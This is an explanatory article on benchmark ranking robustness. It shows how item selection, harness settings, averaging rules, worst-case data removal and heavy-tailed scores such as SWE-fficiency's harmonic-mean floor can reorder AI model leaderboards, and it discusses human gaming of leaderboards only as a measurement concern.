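# How a few extreme items and deliberate gaming change AI benchmark rankings

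## From item results to a ranking

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, for comparing AI systems. An *item* is one unit that the evaluator marks, and may be a question, a coding task, a prompt, or a single indicator in a table of company safety practices. The evaluator runs several systems on the same items, reduces each system's results to one number, the *aggregate score*, and sorts the systems by that number. A system's *rank* is its position in the sorted list, and its *lead* over another system is the difference between their aggregate scores. A leaderboard is the published list. A *preference leaderboard* uses votes instead of marked answers. Users pick the better of two systems' replies to the same prompt, and the site turns the votes into scores.

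People use rankings to make decisions. A company that wants a large language model (LLM) to summarise its sales reports can choose among hundreds, and companies often narrow the choice with a ranking platform, according to MIT News (*Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, 2026). Esposito and Zhang point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that a claim to "state-of-the-art performance" is almost always a claim about a benchmark, and that the scores later appear in press releases and regulatory filings. Investors and regulators read those documents, so a rank can affect a company's funding and how its safety claims are received.

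Small differences in score also attract attention. In August 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model" because it had scored 52 on a well-known index. With 27 billion parameters, it tied with a model he presumed to be far larger and came one point behind two others that have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion.

### One index, step by step

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which divides the work into selecting benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Dividing it further, into six steps, makes it easier to see where someone makes a decision. The index that Willison quoted, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, is a convenient example because the company documents most of its choices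 in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The details below are for version 5.0.1.

The first step is to choose the items. The index draws on nine evaluations, which range from 40 physics problems to 3,000 factual questions. The 40 problems come from a set of 70 called CritPt. Artificial Analysis left out the other 30 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. This is reasonable, because an item that every system passes or every system fails cannot separate them, but it also widens the gaps between scores. For example, if two systems both solve the 30 easy problems and differ by four on the rest, the same answers put them 5.7 percentage points apart on the full set and 10 points apart on the hard subset.

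The evaluator then chooses a *harness*, the software and settings that present items to a system and score its output, and runs the benchmark. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Artificial Analysis uses an agent program called mini-swe-agent, stops each attempt after 500 steps and runs every task three times. It also sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The default is 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

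*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) gives evidence that settings like these decide the order of closely ranked models. The study compared 12 models under many equally defensible configurations. On average, 85 percent of the answers credited to a model could turn wrong under some other configuration. That configuration can differ from answer to answer, so the figure does not mean that any single one removes 85 percent of a score. The study also compared the eleven pairs of adjacent models on items where neither model's result changed with the configuration. On these items, five pairs had identical results, four differed on exactly one item, and two had differences that cancelled out. Nearly all of the lead between adjacent models therefore came from items whose result depended on the configuration. Outsiders often cannot trace such effects because evaluators frequently leave the prompt and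 temperature out of their reports, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes.

Each output then needs a mark. One of the nine evaluations, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents and 1,275 marking criteria, or about 13 per task. The headline score counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion, so an answer that meets 12 of 13 scores zero. The secondary measure is the average share of criteria met, which would give the same answer 0.92. A model that narrowly misses on most tasks can therefore rank below one that is perfect on some tasks and very poor on the rest under the headline score, but above it under the secondary measure. The choice of judge also matters. Surge AI, which created the test, uses a different LLM as judge from Artificial Analysis and supplies the documents in a different form. Artificial Analysis warns that the two companies' scores are not directly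 comparable, even though the tasks are the same.

Combining the marks means choosing weights. In a weighted average, let xᵢ be a system's mark on item i, between 0 and 1, and let wᵢ be the weight of that item, with all the weights adding up to 1. The aggregate score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the lead of system A over system B is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢᴬ − xᵢᴮ) over all items. Items on which A and B get the same mark drop out of the lead altogether, however many there are.

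The Intelligence Index weights four categories equally. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. The average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Such small gaps come from rounding and from a component that Artificial Analysis freezes. The weights of individual items are much less even. CritPt and HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 exam questions, each make up 10 percent of the index, so one CritPt problem counts for 0.25 index points and one exam question for 0.01.

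AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks, enters the index as an Elo rating, the kind of scale used in chess, rather than as an average of marks. The rating is based on comparisons between submissions and comes from a statistical model related to Bradley–Terry, which turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per system. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. At the task set's 15 percent weight, a gap of 100 rating points is therefore worth 0.75 index points, the same as three CritPt problems. This conversion is the company's choice and does not follow from the data, and the company says it may update it as models improve.

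To turn scores into a ranking, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways that Chatbot Arena, the best-known preference leaderboard, has ranked models. The first sorts them by score. The second gives each score a confidence interval, a range that allows for sampling error, and sets a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Several models that the first method would rank separately can then share first place.

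Publishers also choose how long a score stays fixed and when to change the items. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index. In version 5.0 it also dropped an evaluation that had counted up to version 4.3.2, so a rank is meaningful only within a version. Willison's one-point gap came from an earlier mix of tests; in the current mix, four CritPt problems are worth one point. Official advice does not cover this whole process. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, leaves out how to build evaluations and how to interpret results.

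### How far two rankings agree

A different choice at any of these steps can produce a different ranking, and researchers usually describe the change with one of two coefficients. Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

*Kendall's tau* looks at pairs of systems. Among n systems there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. If C of them stand in the same order in both rankings and D stand in opposite orders, then, provided there are no ties,

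τ = (C − D) / (n(n−1)/2)

Suppose one ranking orders four systems A, B, C, D and another orders them A, B, D, C. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

*Spearman correlation* looks at how many places each system moved. With d for the difference between a system's two ranks, and again without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the same example, C and D each move one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. The table compares several other orders with A, B, C, D.

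| Second ranking | Pairs kept / reversed | Kendall's tau | Sum of d² | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 5 / 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.80 |
| B, A, C, D | 5 / 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.80 |
| B, A, D, C | 4 / 2 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.60 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 / 3 | 0.00 | 12 | −0.20 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 / 6 | −1.00 | 20 | −1.00 |

Swapping the top two systems lowers tau exactly as much as swapping the bottom two (first two rows). In a list of 100 systems, swapping the top two leaves tau at 0.9996, so a tau close to 1 is not evidence that first place is secure.

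Spearman also tends to be higher than tau when two rankings disagree only mildly. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks rather than models, removed models at random from its data, recomputed the ranking and compared it with the original. With a tenth of the models removed, Spearman was 0.99 and tau was 0.94. With half removed, they were 0.95 and 0.81. Tau is easier to picture because, without ties, a value of 0.81 means that about one pair of benchmarks in eleven changed order.

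### Chance, removal and gaming

A ranking can be "robust" in three senses, and it may be robust in one but not another. Its order might stay the same with a fresh random sample of items, after removing the few items that most support it, or when someone tries to change it.

In an invented example, systems A and B take a test of 10,000 items. A alone passes 22 of them, B alone passes 2, and both pass or both fail the other 9,976. A therefore leads by 20 items, or 0.2 percentage points.

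That lead is small, but chance is unlikely to overturn it. If 22 and 2 in 10,000 are the true rates, the probability that B draws level or goes ahead on a fresh set of 10,000 items is below one in ten thousand. Yet deleting 21 of the 22 items that only A passes, which is 0.21 percent of the test, would put B ahead by two items to one. The results don't show whether B's developer could cause the same reversal. The developer needs 21 more passes to take the lead, and can train the system on the answers if the questions and answers are public, but may have no way to gain those passes if the evaluator keeps them secret.

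Ordinary statistical methods apply to the question about a fresh sample. A 2026 NIST publication on statistical models for evaluation, announced in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Sampling error from the choice of items matters to someone choosing a system for other work, but not to someone who only wants to know which system did better on these 10,000 items.

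*Worst-case removal* means dropping the entries that most support a ranking. On real leaderboards, it can change the ranking far more easily than random removal does. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1 percent of the 29,845 votes from Vision Arena, a preference leaderboard for models that handle images, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first every time. When they instead deleted 28 chosen votes, less than 0.1 percent of the total, another model came first. On Chatbot Arena, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 random deletions of about 575 votes each, but lost first place when they deleted two chosen votes out of 57,477. Random deletion of 1 percent is a mild version of the chance test because it keeps 99 percent of the data, and a wholly new sample of votes would change the scores more. But that probably doesn't explain why two chosen votes could do what 575 random ones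 usually didn't.

Worst-case removal measures how much of the evidence for a ranking comes from a few entries. It doesn't predict that anyone will delete those two votes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that if first place depends on two or three votes among tens of thousands, a user cannot assume the leader will keep outperforming the others in practice. Some of the influential votes also looked like mistakes, in which the user picked the clearly worse answer. The removal check also doesn't assume, as the usual calculation for a fresh sample does, that the votes are independent draws from one population. That assumption is doubtful when the same people vote many times.

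How much a low removal count should worry a reader still depends on which items are removed. If the 21 items in the invented example all came from one narrow topic, a test without that topic would be reasonable, and B would win it. If they were scattered at random, removing them would mostly confirm that A and B are very close.

*Gaming* means raising a score or rank by methods that do not improve the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Its feasibility depends on the access, money and effort required, and so on the evaluator's procedures, which a table of scores doesn't show. Attackers can also add data instead of deleting it. In 2025 experiments cited by Huang and colleagues, Min and colleagues changed top ranks on Chatbot Arena by adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million. A ranking can also be sensitive to a few items yet hard to game. If the leader on a secret 40-item test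 is ahead by one item, the next 40 items could easily change the order, but a rival's developer might still have no practical way to influence it.

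## How much one item can weigh in an average

Most benchmarks combine their items with an average, and for an average the removal count is easy to find. Suppose systems A and B take the same n items, all with equal weight, and A leads. Subtract B's mark from A's on each item and call the difference dᵢ. The differences add up to a total, D, and the lead is D/n. Deleting an item takes its difference out of the total and shortens the test equally for both systems, so A stays ahead as long as the remaining differences add up to more than zero. To reverse the order with as few deletions as possible, sort the differences from largest to smallest and delete from the top until the deleted ones add up to more than D:

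removal count = smallest k for which d₍₁₎ + d₍₂₎ + … + d₍ₖ₎ > D

Here d₍₁₎ is the largest difference, d₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. No other k items do better, because the k largest differences have the largest possible sum. With unequal weights, the same procedure works with wᵢdᵢ in place of dᵢ.

On a pass/fail item, the difference between two systems' scores is 1, 0 or −1. Suppose A solves 21 of 30 items and B solves 20, with four items that only A solved and three that only B solved. Each item is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is A's entire lead. Deleting one of A's four items leaves both systems with 20 out of 29. Deleting a second leaves A with 19 and B with 20 out of 28. In general, the removal count on a pass/fail test is the lead in items plus one, however long the test is, unless B solved nothing that A missed, in which case deletions can produce a tie but not a reversal.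 The removal count therefore adds little information beyond the lead on such tests. It becomes informative when some differences are much larger than others.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) defines the same quantity for statistical analyses in general, as the smallest share of the data whose removal changes a result by a given amount. The general version is hard to compute because an exact search has to rerun the analysis without each subset that could be removed. Even a simple example in the paper needs over a billion reruns, which would take more than 33 years at one second each. An exact check takes a lot of computation even for ordinary linear regression, according to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024). The usual shortcut is to estimate how much each data point influences the result, sort the estimates, and add them up until they exceed the original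 result. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) does this for gene-expression data. The shortcut is exact for the difference between two averages but only approximate for votes on a preference leaderboard, because the effect of one vote depends on the others.

### Small tests and repeated runs

In 2025, many papers on reasoning models reported results on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from the 2024 qualifying exams for the USA Math Olympiad. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on AIME'24 and two other math tests. They changed only the random seed between runs, a number that determines the random choices a model makes while generating text. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs.

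The upper figure, 15 points, looks too high for a standard deviation. If the answers to the 30 problems vary independently, the standard deviation of a single run is at most 9.1 points, and it reaches that only when the model has an even chance on every problem. The 15 points are probably the difference between low and high runs. But even 5 points is more than one problem is worth, and many of the improvements researchers claimed at the time were not much larger. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other groups had built by further training one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the gains fell within the range of the original model's own runs. Running one model on five different computing clusters also changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

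Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, which divides the standard deviation by about three if the runs are independent. Fewer runs may not be enough. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) warned in Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* that two averages of five runs each could differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME, and they generated 50 to 64 answers per problem for the 2025 exam. Averaging reduces the luck of a single run, but each problem still counts for 3.3 points. A model that happens to be good at the geometry in one year's exam will keep that advantage in every run.

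Newer benchmarks have the same difficulty when their tasks take hours to run. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 coding agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs. A single task is worth up to 3.1 points. Most agents did every task once, but GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview did every task three times, and their scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. From third place to tenth, no agent is more than 2.5 points ahead of the next. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the top two agents as ahead of the others but do not claim that any two neighbours below them are in the right order.

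### Heavy-tailed scores

In all of these tests, one item can move the average by at most its share of the test. This limit doesn't apply when scores have no upper bound, as with points in a video game or how many times faster a program runs.

Suppose system A scores 1 on nine items and 21 on the tenth, and system B scores 2 on all ten. A's mean is 3.0 and B's is 2.0. The tenth item supplies 21 of A's 30 points, so its weight share is 70 percent. The median, the middle value, is 1 for A and 2 for B. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is about 1.36 for A and 2 for B. Subtracting B's score from A's on each item gives −1 nine times and 19 once, so the sum of the differences, D, is 10. Removing the tenth item lowers A's mean to 1 and leaves B's at 2, which reverses the ranking, so the removal count is one.

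A's first place may be right, depending on what the scores measure. If they are dollars earned on ten jobs, A earned more, $30 to B's $20. If they are marks for ten separate skills, most people would probably choose B.

The usual margin of error for an average doesn't reliably reveal this problem. It depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √n. For the ten differences above, the mean is 1 and the standard error is 2.0, so an evaluator would correctly report that the lead is uncertain. But the margin of error can mislead when a test happens to contain no extreme item. Suppose that one in ten of all possible items is of the kind on which A scores 21. A's true lead is then 1.0, but 35 percent of ten-item tests will contain no such item. On those tests, every difference is −1 and the standard error is zero, so the evaluator would report with complete confidence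 that B is better.

The bootstrap, another common method, has the same weakness. It repeatedly samples items from the test at random, with replacement, and measures how much the lead varies between samples. It cannot draw an extreme item that the test does not contain. If the test contains one, the lead in each sample depends almost entirely on how many copies of that item it includes. In the example, B leads in the 35 percent of samples with no copy, and a 95 percent interval for the lead runs from −1 to 5.

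Adding items usually makes an average more reliable, but not if the scores have a heavy enough tail. In a common model, the probability of a score above x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the sample standard deviation keeps growing as the test gets longer, and neither the usual standard error nor the ordinary bootstrap ever becomes accurate. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite average to estimate. These problems arise when generalizing to new items, but one item decides the order even when the comparison is limited to the ten items in the example.

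Bounded marks avoid most of this. If every mark lies between 0 and 1, each deletion reduces D by at most 1, so a reversal needs more than D deletions. For a lead of 2 points on 500 items, D is 10, so the removal count is at least 11. The standard error of a system's score is also at most 0.5/√n, which is 2.2 points on 500 items but 9.1 points on 30. A bound only helps if it is reasonably close to the ordinary marks. If most items score around 1 and the maximum is 1,000, one item can still outweigh hundreds.

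Heavy tails can make a ranking more reliable when they occur across systems rather than across items. *Modeling the Variability of Rankings* (Hall and Miller, 2010) studies rankings in which each competitor has a true quality that the ranker observes n times with noise. If the true qualities have a light tail, as in a normal distribution, the number of correct top places grows roughly with the fourth root of n, so doubling that number takes about 16 times as much data. With a heavy tail, the best competitors are further apart, so more of the top places are correct. When Hall and Miller ranked universities by papers in *Nature*, for example, one year of data was enough to be reasonably sure that Harvard came first. An aggregate score alone does not show whether a system is far ahead on most items or only on one.

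### What each average does with an extreme item

The main alternatives to the arithmetic mean combine the marks differently. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n marks, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. The harmonic mean is n/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ), the reciprocal of the marks' average reciprocal. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the marks at each end. The interquartile mean, for example, drops the lowest and highest quarters. A win rate is the share of items on which one system beats another.

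The table starts with an invented system that scores 2 on each of ten items, then multiplies or divides one of those scores by 100. The rival in the last row scores 1.5 on every item.

| Summary | All ten items at 2 | One item raised to 200 | One item lowered to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.00 | 21.80 | 1.80 |
| Geometric mean | 2.00 | 3.17 | 1.26 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.00 | 2.22 | 0.18 |
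| Median | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one item off each end | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Interquartile mean | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Win rate against the rival | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A very high score on one item dominates the arithmetic mean, and a very low score dominates the harmonic mean. In the geometric mean, a hundredfold gain on one item cancels a hundredfold loss on another. A single zero makes both the geometric and harmonic means zero regardless of the other scores, so evaluators who use them usually set a minimum score above zero.

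The extreme item barely changes the summaries in the last four rows, but they have drawbacks. A system can score zero on nearly half the items without changing its median. A win rate doesn't depend on the size of each win, and pairwise win rates can form a cycle. If three systems finish in the order A, B, C on one item, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two items out of three.

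Computer scientists were arguing about these choices long before LLMs. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued for using the geometric mean rather than the arithmetic mean to summarise normalised results, which are expressed as multiples of a reference machine's. Suppose machine X runs two programs in 1 and 100 seconds, and machine Y runs them in 4 and 50. As multiples of X's times, Y's times are 4 and 0.5, which average 2.25, so Y looks slower. As multiples of Y's times, X's times are 0.25 and 2, which average 1.125, so X looks slower. The geometric mean gives Y 1.41 times X's running time whichever machine is the reference.

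Critics object that this consistent answer doesn't correspond to how long anyone waits. Running both programs takes 101 seconds on X and 54 on Y, yet the geometric mean favours X. If n programs each take one second at first and then run s₁, s₂, …, sₙ times faster, together they take 1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ seconds, so the overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the individual speedups. Eeckhout's 2024 article "R.I.P. Geomean Speedup" recommends a harmonic mean over equal amounts of work or time. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) cites it in support of its own scoring rule. The geometric mean seems easier to defend when nobody knows which mix of programs a user will run.

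The choice of measure can still decide which model ranks first on a new benchmark. Liu and colleagues score each program by the fraction of running time it saves, so a correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5 and no program can earn more than 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5.5 on this measure, 67.4 percent to 59.4 percent, but Opus 5.5 leads on geometric mean speedup, 3.94 to 3.83. Part of the 8-point gap arises because the provider's safety classifiers stopped three Opus 5.5 runs, which count as failures. Opus 5.5 averaged 65.6 percent on the other 29 tasks.

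Large speedups also count for more in the geometric mean. Going from ten times faster to forty times faster adds only 0.075 to the fraction of time saved, but is two more doublings in the geometric mean. In an earlier version of the benchmark, two of the 32 tasks accounted for 22.1 percent of all credit under the savings rule and 38.4 percent when Liu and colleagues scored the logarithm of the speedup instead. Switching to the logarithm also moved Hy4-Preview ahead of GPT-6 Astra into first place.

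### Atari scores

Much of the practical experience with heavy-tailed scores in AI comes from Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward. Researchers rescale each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. On some games, an agent can score many times the human level. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that would inflate the mean on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows two to three hours of play on each.

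Researchers on Atari 100k commonly used the median for this reason, usually with three or five training runs per algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see how much published results might depend on luck. They found that the median needs 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, more than most research groups can run. It is also biased when there are few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 by 0.03 on average, over a third of SPR's 0.08 improvement on a rival algorithm.

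They prefer the interquartile mean, calculated across all runs and games together. Like the median, it is insensitive to a few extreme scores, but it uses half the data and so varies less than the median. They also recommend bootstrap intervals, but warn that these are too narrow with only three runs. The interquartile mean has since become common in Atari research. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because a few unusually high runs can make the ordinary mean overstate typical performance.

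The two averages can rank a pair of algorithms in opposite orders, even when both differences look certain. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compares the algorithm IMPALA with a variant, IMPALA-Macro, on 56 Atari tasks. IMPALA has the lower mean, 16.55 against 18.01, but the higher interquartile mean, 3.17 against 2.69. The two algorithms' 95 percent intervals do not overlap on either average. These intervals may be too narrow, since each task had only three runs. If they are roughly right, which algorithm is better depends on whether the games with the highest scores ought to count, and more runs would not settle that.

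Another solution is to limit the scores. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports scores clipped to between 0 and 1 on 57 games. No single game can then dominate the average, but an agent that plays at ten times the human level gets the same score as one that only matches it.

### Ten tasks out of 498

SWE-fficiency, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, consists of 498 tasks from nine Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. In each task an agent receives the library's code and a slow program that uses it, and has to make the program faster without breaking the library's tests. A human expert has already done so, and the agent's mark is its *speedup ratio* (SR), the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the program five times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24. The aggregate score is a harmonic mean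 in which no ratio counts as less than 0.001:

score = 498 / Σ [1 / max(SRᵢ, 0.001)]

A task's share of the weight is its own term, 1/max(SRᵢ, 0.001), divided by the sum of the terms for all 498 tasks. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum. A task on which the agent is ten times faster than the expert adds 0.1, so even a very large speedup lowers the sum by less than 1 compared with matching the expert. A task at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000, about twice what all 498 tasks would add if the agent matched the expert on every one. Ma and colleagues say they introduced the floor so that near-zero ratios would not dominate the score.

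Agents can reach such low ratios by failing. A patch that breaks the tests counts as no change to the code, so its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. A failure therefore adds 2 to the sum if the expert doubled the speed, and 1,000 if the expert made the program a thousand times faster or more. The largest expert speedup in the set is about 249,000-fold. The rule also gives a patch that breaks the tests a higher ratio than a correct patch that slows the program down.

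In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues calculated each task's share of the weight for eight public submissions. The worst task carried 6.3 to 33.6 percent of the weight, depending on the submission. The worst five carried 31.4 to 73.1 percent, and the worst ten carried 58.5 to 82.8 percent. With equal weights, ten tasks would carry 2 percent.

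A low share for the worst task doesn't show that a score is robust. The 6.3 percent must belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest-ranked of the eight. Its score of 0.0313 implies a sum of about 15,900, and one task at the floor makes up 6.3 percent of that. By the same reasoning, the model has at least five such tasks.

The 33.6 percent comes from one task attempted by Claude Opus 4.5, which leads the ranking with a score of 0.225. Its ratio on that task was 0.00134, meaning that the program took about 750 times as long with the model's patch as with the expert's. The score implies that the reciprocals of the model's ratios add up to 2,213, and this task accounts for 746 of that. Without the task, the score would be 497/1,467, or about 0.34.

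Opus 4.5 still ranked first, so that task did not lower its rank, but another one could. GPT-5, in second place with 0.157, has a sum of 3,170, which is 957 more than that of Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had failed on a task where it now matches a thousandfold speedup by the expert, its sum would have grown by 999. GPT-5 would then have ranked above it, with the other 497 results unchanged.

Ma and colleagues report that agents on average achieve less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup. But the median ratio for Opus 4.5 is 0.986, almost equal to the expert's result, so the average does not show how a typical patch performs.

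To see how much the floor matters, Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.5. A bad task then adds at most 2 to the sum, so compared with matching the expert, it can raise the sum by about as much as a very good task can lower it. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order.

| Submission | Official score (rank) | Score with floor 0.5 (rank) | Median ratio | Tasks faster than the expert | Rank on GSO |
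|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 | 212 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 | 228 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 | 258 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 | 259 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 0.858 | 164 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 0.919 | 185 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 | 235 | 4 |
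| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 0.497 | 38 | 8 |

The last column comes from GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks. GSO counts a task as solved only if the patch is correct and at least as fast as the expert's, so every task is worth 0.98 points and a disastrous patch lowers the score no more than a slightly slow one. The two benchmarks' official rankings order 9 of 28 pairs differently, with a Spearman correlation of 0.45. Setting the floor at 0.5 reduces this to 3 pairs and raises the correlation to 0.90, as calculated from the table. When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results with GSO's pass/fail rule, the correlation was 0.76. When they applied the official SWE-fficiency rule to the GSO results, agreement with the official SWE-fficiency ranking was 0.24.

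The agreement with GSO under the 0.5 floor suggests that much of the disagreement between the two benchmarks comes from how they count a few very bad results rather than from the typical task. However, the comparison covers only eight submissions and doesn't establish 0.5 as the right floor. Chen and colleagues present that floor only as a diagnostic.

### Do the expert speedups hold up?

All these marks depend on the expert's patch being a stable reference. Chen and colleagues tested this by rerunning the expert patches for all 740 tasks in GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, in three rounds on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. They checked whether each patch still met the rule that had qualified the task for its benchmark.

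| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 reruns | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical variation between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

SWE-Perf varies least between reruns but has the worst result, because its expert patches change the running time by a median of only 0.03 percent. A tiny disturbance can turn an improvement that small into a slowdown. The criterion is strict, since one failure in 12 reruns disqualifies a task, and a few tasks failed for unrelated reasons such as a missing file. Even so, an SWE-Perf score seems to be weak evidence that one agent writes faster code than another.

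The references for SWE-fficiency are mostly sound. Ma and colleagues also report that scores vary by less than 0.5 percent between measurements on one fixed machine, and conclude that differences in rank reflect real differences in capability. But repeated measurements only show that the same outputs get nearly the same score, not whether that score depends on ten tasks or on 498.

Very low ratios also come mostly from tasks where another agent managed to speed the program up. For each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed every rerun, Chen and colleagues took the best patch from ten public submissions. The best patch was correct on all 450 tasks, faster than the original code on 449, and at least as fast as the expert's on 384.

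### When a strict penalty is right

There is a good argument for letting bad results count heavily. The reciprocal of the speedup ratio is the program's running time relative to the expert's version. If every program took one second after the expert's patch, all 498 would take 498 seconds with the expert's patches and 2,213 seconds with Opus 4.5's, including 746 for a single program. Someone who has to run all of them would notice the difference, but the median of 0.986 does not show it. Chen and colleagues accept that severe penalties are reasonable and that some users need them.

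Trimming can hide the failures that matter. If one agent matches the expert on every task, and another matches the expert on 76 percent of tasks and breaks the code on the rest, both have an interquartile mean of 1. For a company that lets the second agent change its software without review, those failures are probably the most important fact about it. The same problem arises in safety tests, where finding a rare failure may be the whole reason for testing. Evaluators can weight failures by severity there instead of trimming.

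It is less clear that the SWE-fficiency formula penalises the right failures. The calculation in seconds assumed that all programs take equally long after the expert's patch, which is unlikely because the expert's speedups vary so widely. Before any changes, the programs take 4.5 seconds on average and up to 257 seconds. If an expert cuts a 4-second program to 4 milliseconds, an agent that fails on it wastes 4 seconds and adds 1,000 to the sum. If the expert halves the running time of a 257-second program, an agent that fails on it wastes over two minutes but adds only 2 to the sum.

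The official order also doesn't follow the number of failures. In Ma and colleagues' results, first-placed Opus 4.5 did break the tests on the lowest share of tasks among 15 models, 9 percent. But GPT-5 ranks above GPT-5.2, even though it broke them on 18 percent of tasks and GPT-5.2 on only 11 percent.

A harmonic mean doesn't have to work this way. The savings rule of Liu and colleagues ranks agents in the same order as a harmonic mean of speedups over the original program, with failures counted as no speedup. Each failure then adds exactly 1 to the sum of reciprocals. As a check, they also divided each speedup by the best any agent achieved on that task, which is close to SWE-fficiency's method of dividing by the expert's speedup. On one task, a solver for large systems of equations, the best speedup was 89-fold, so a failure there added 89. Kimi K3 failed that task and fell from eleventh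 place out of twelve to last, with a score of 0.211. By arithmetic, the task made up 59 percent of Kimi K3's sum, and without it the score would have been about 0.50.

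## How the choice of items shapes a ranking

Two systems' order depends only on the items where their results differ, and on most benchmarks those are a minority. How small a minority depends on the pass rate and on how often the systems fail the same items. If both pass a share p of the items, and r is the correlation between their results, they differ on a share of

2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the results of 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which coding agents fix reported bugs in real software. Early agents solved 40 percent of the tasks on average, and the average correlation between two agents was 0.43. Later agents solved 64 percent, with an average correlation of 0.55. By the formula, two typical early agents differ on about 137 tasks and two typical later ones on about 104. If agents reach 90 percent and the correlation stays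 at 0.55, two typical agents will differ on only about 40 tasks.

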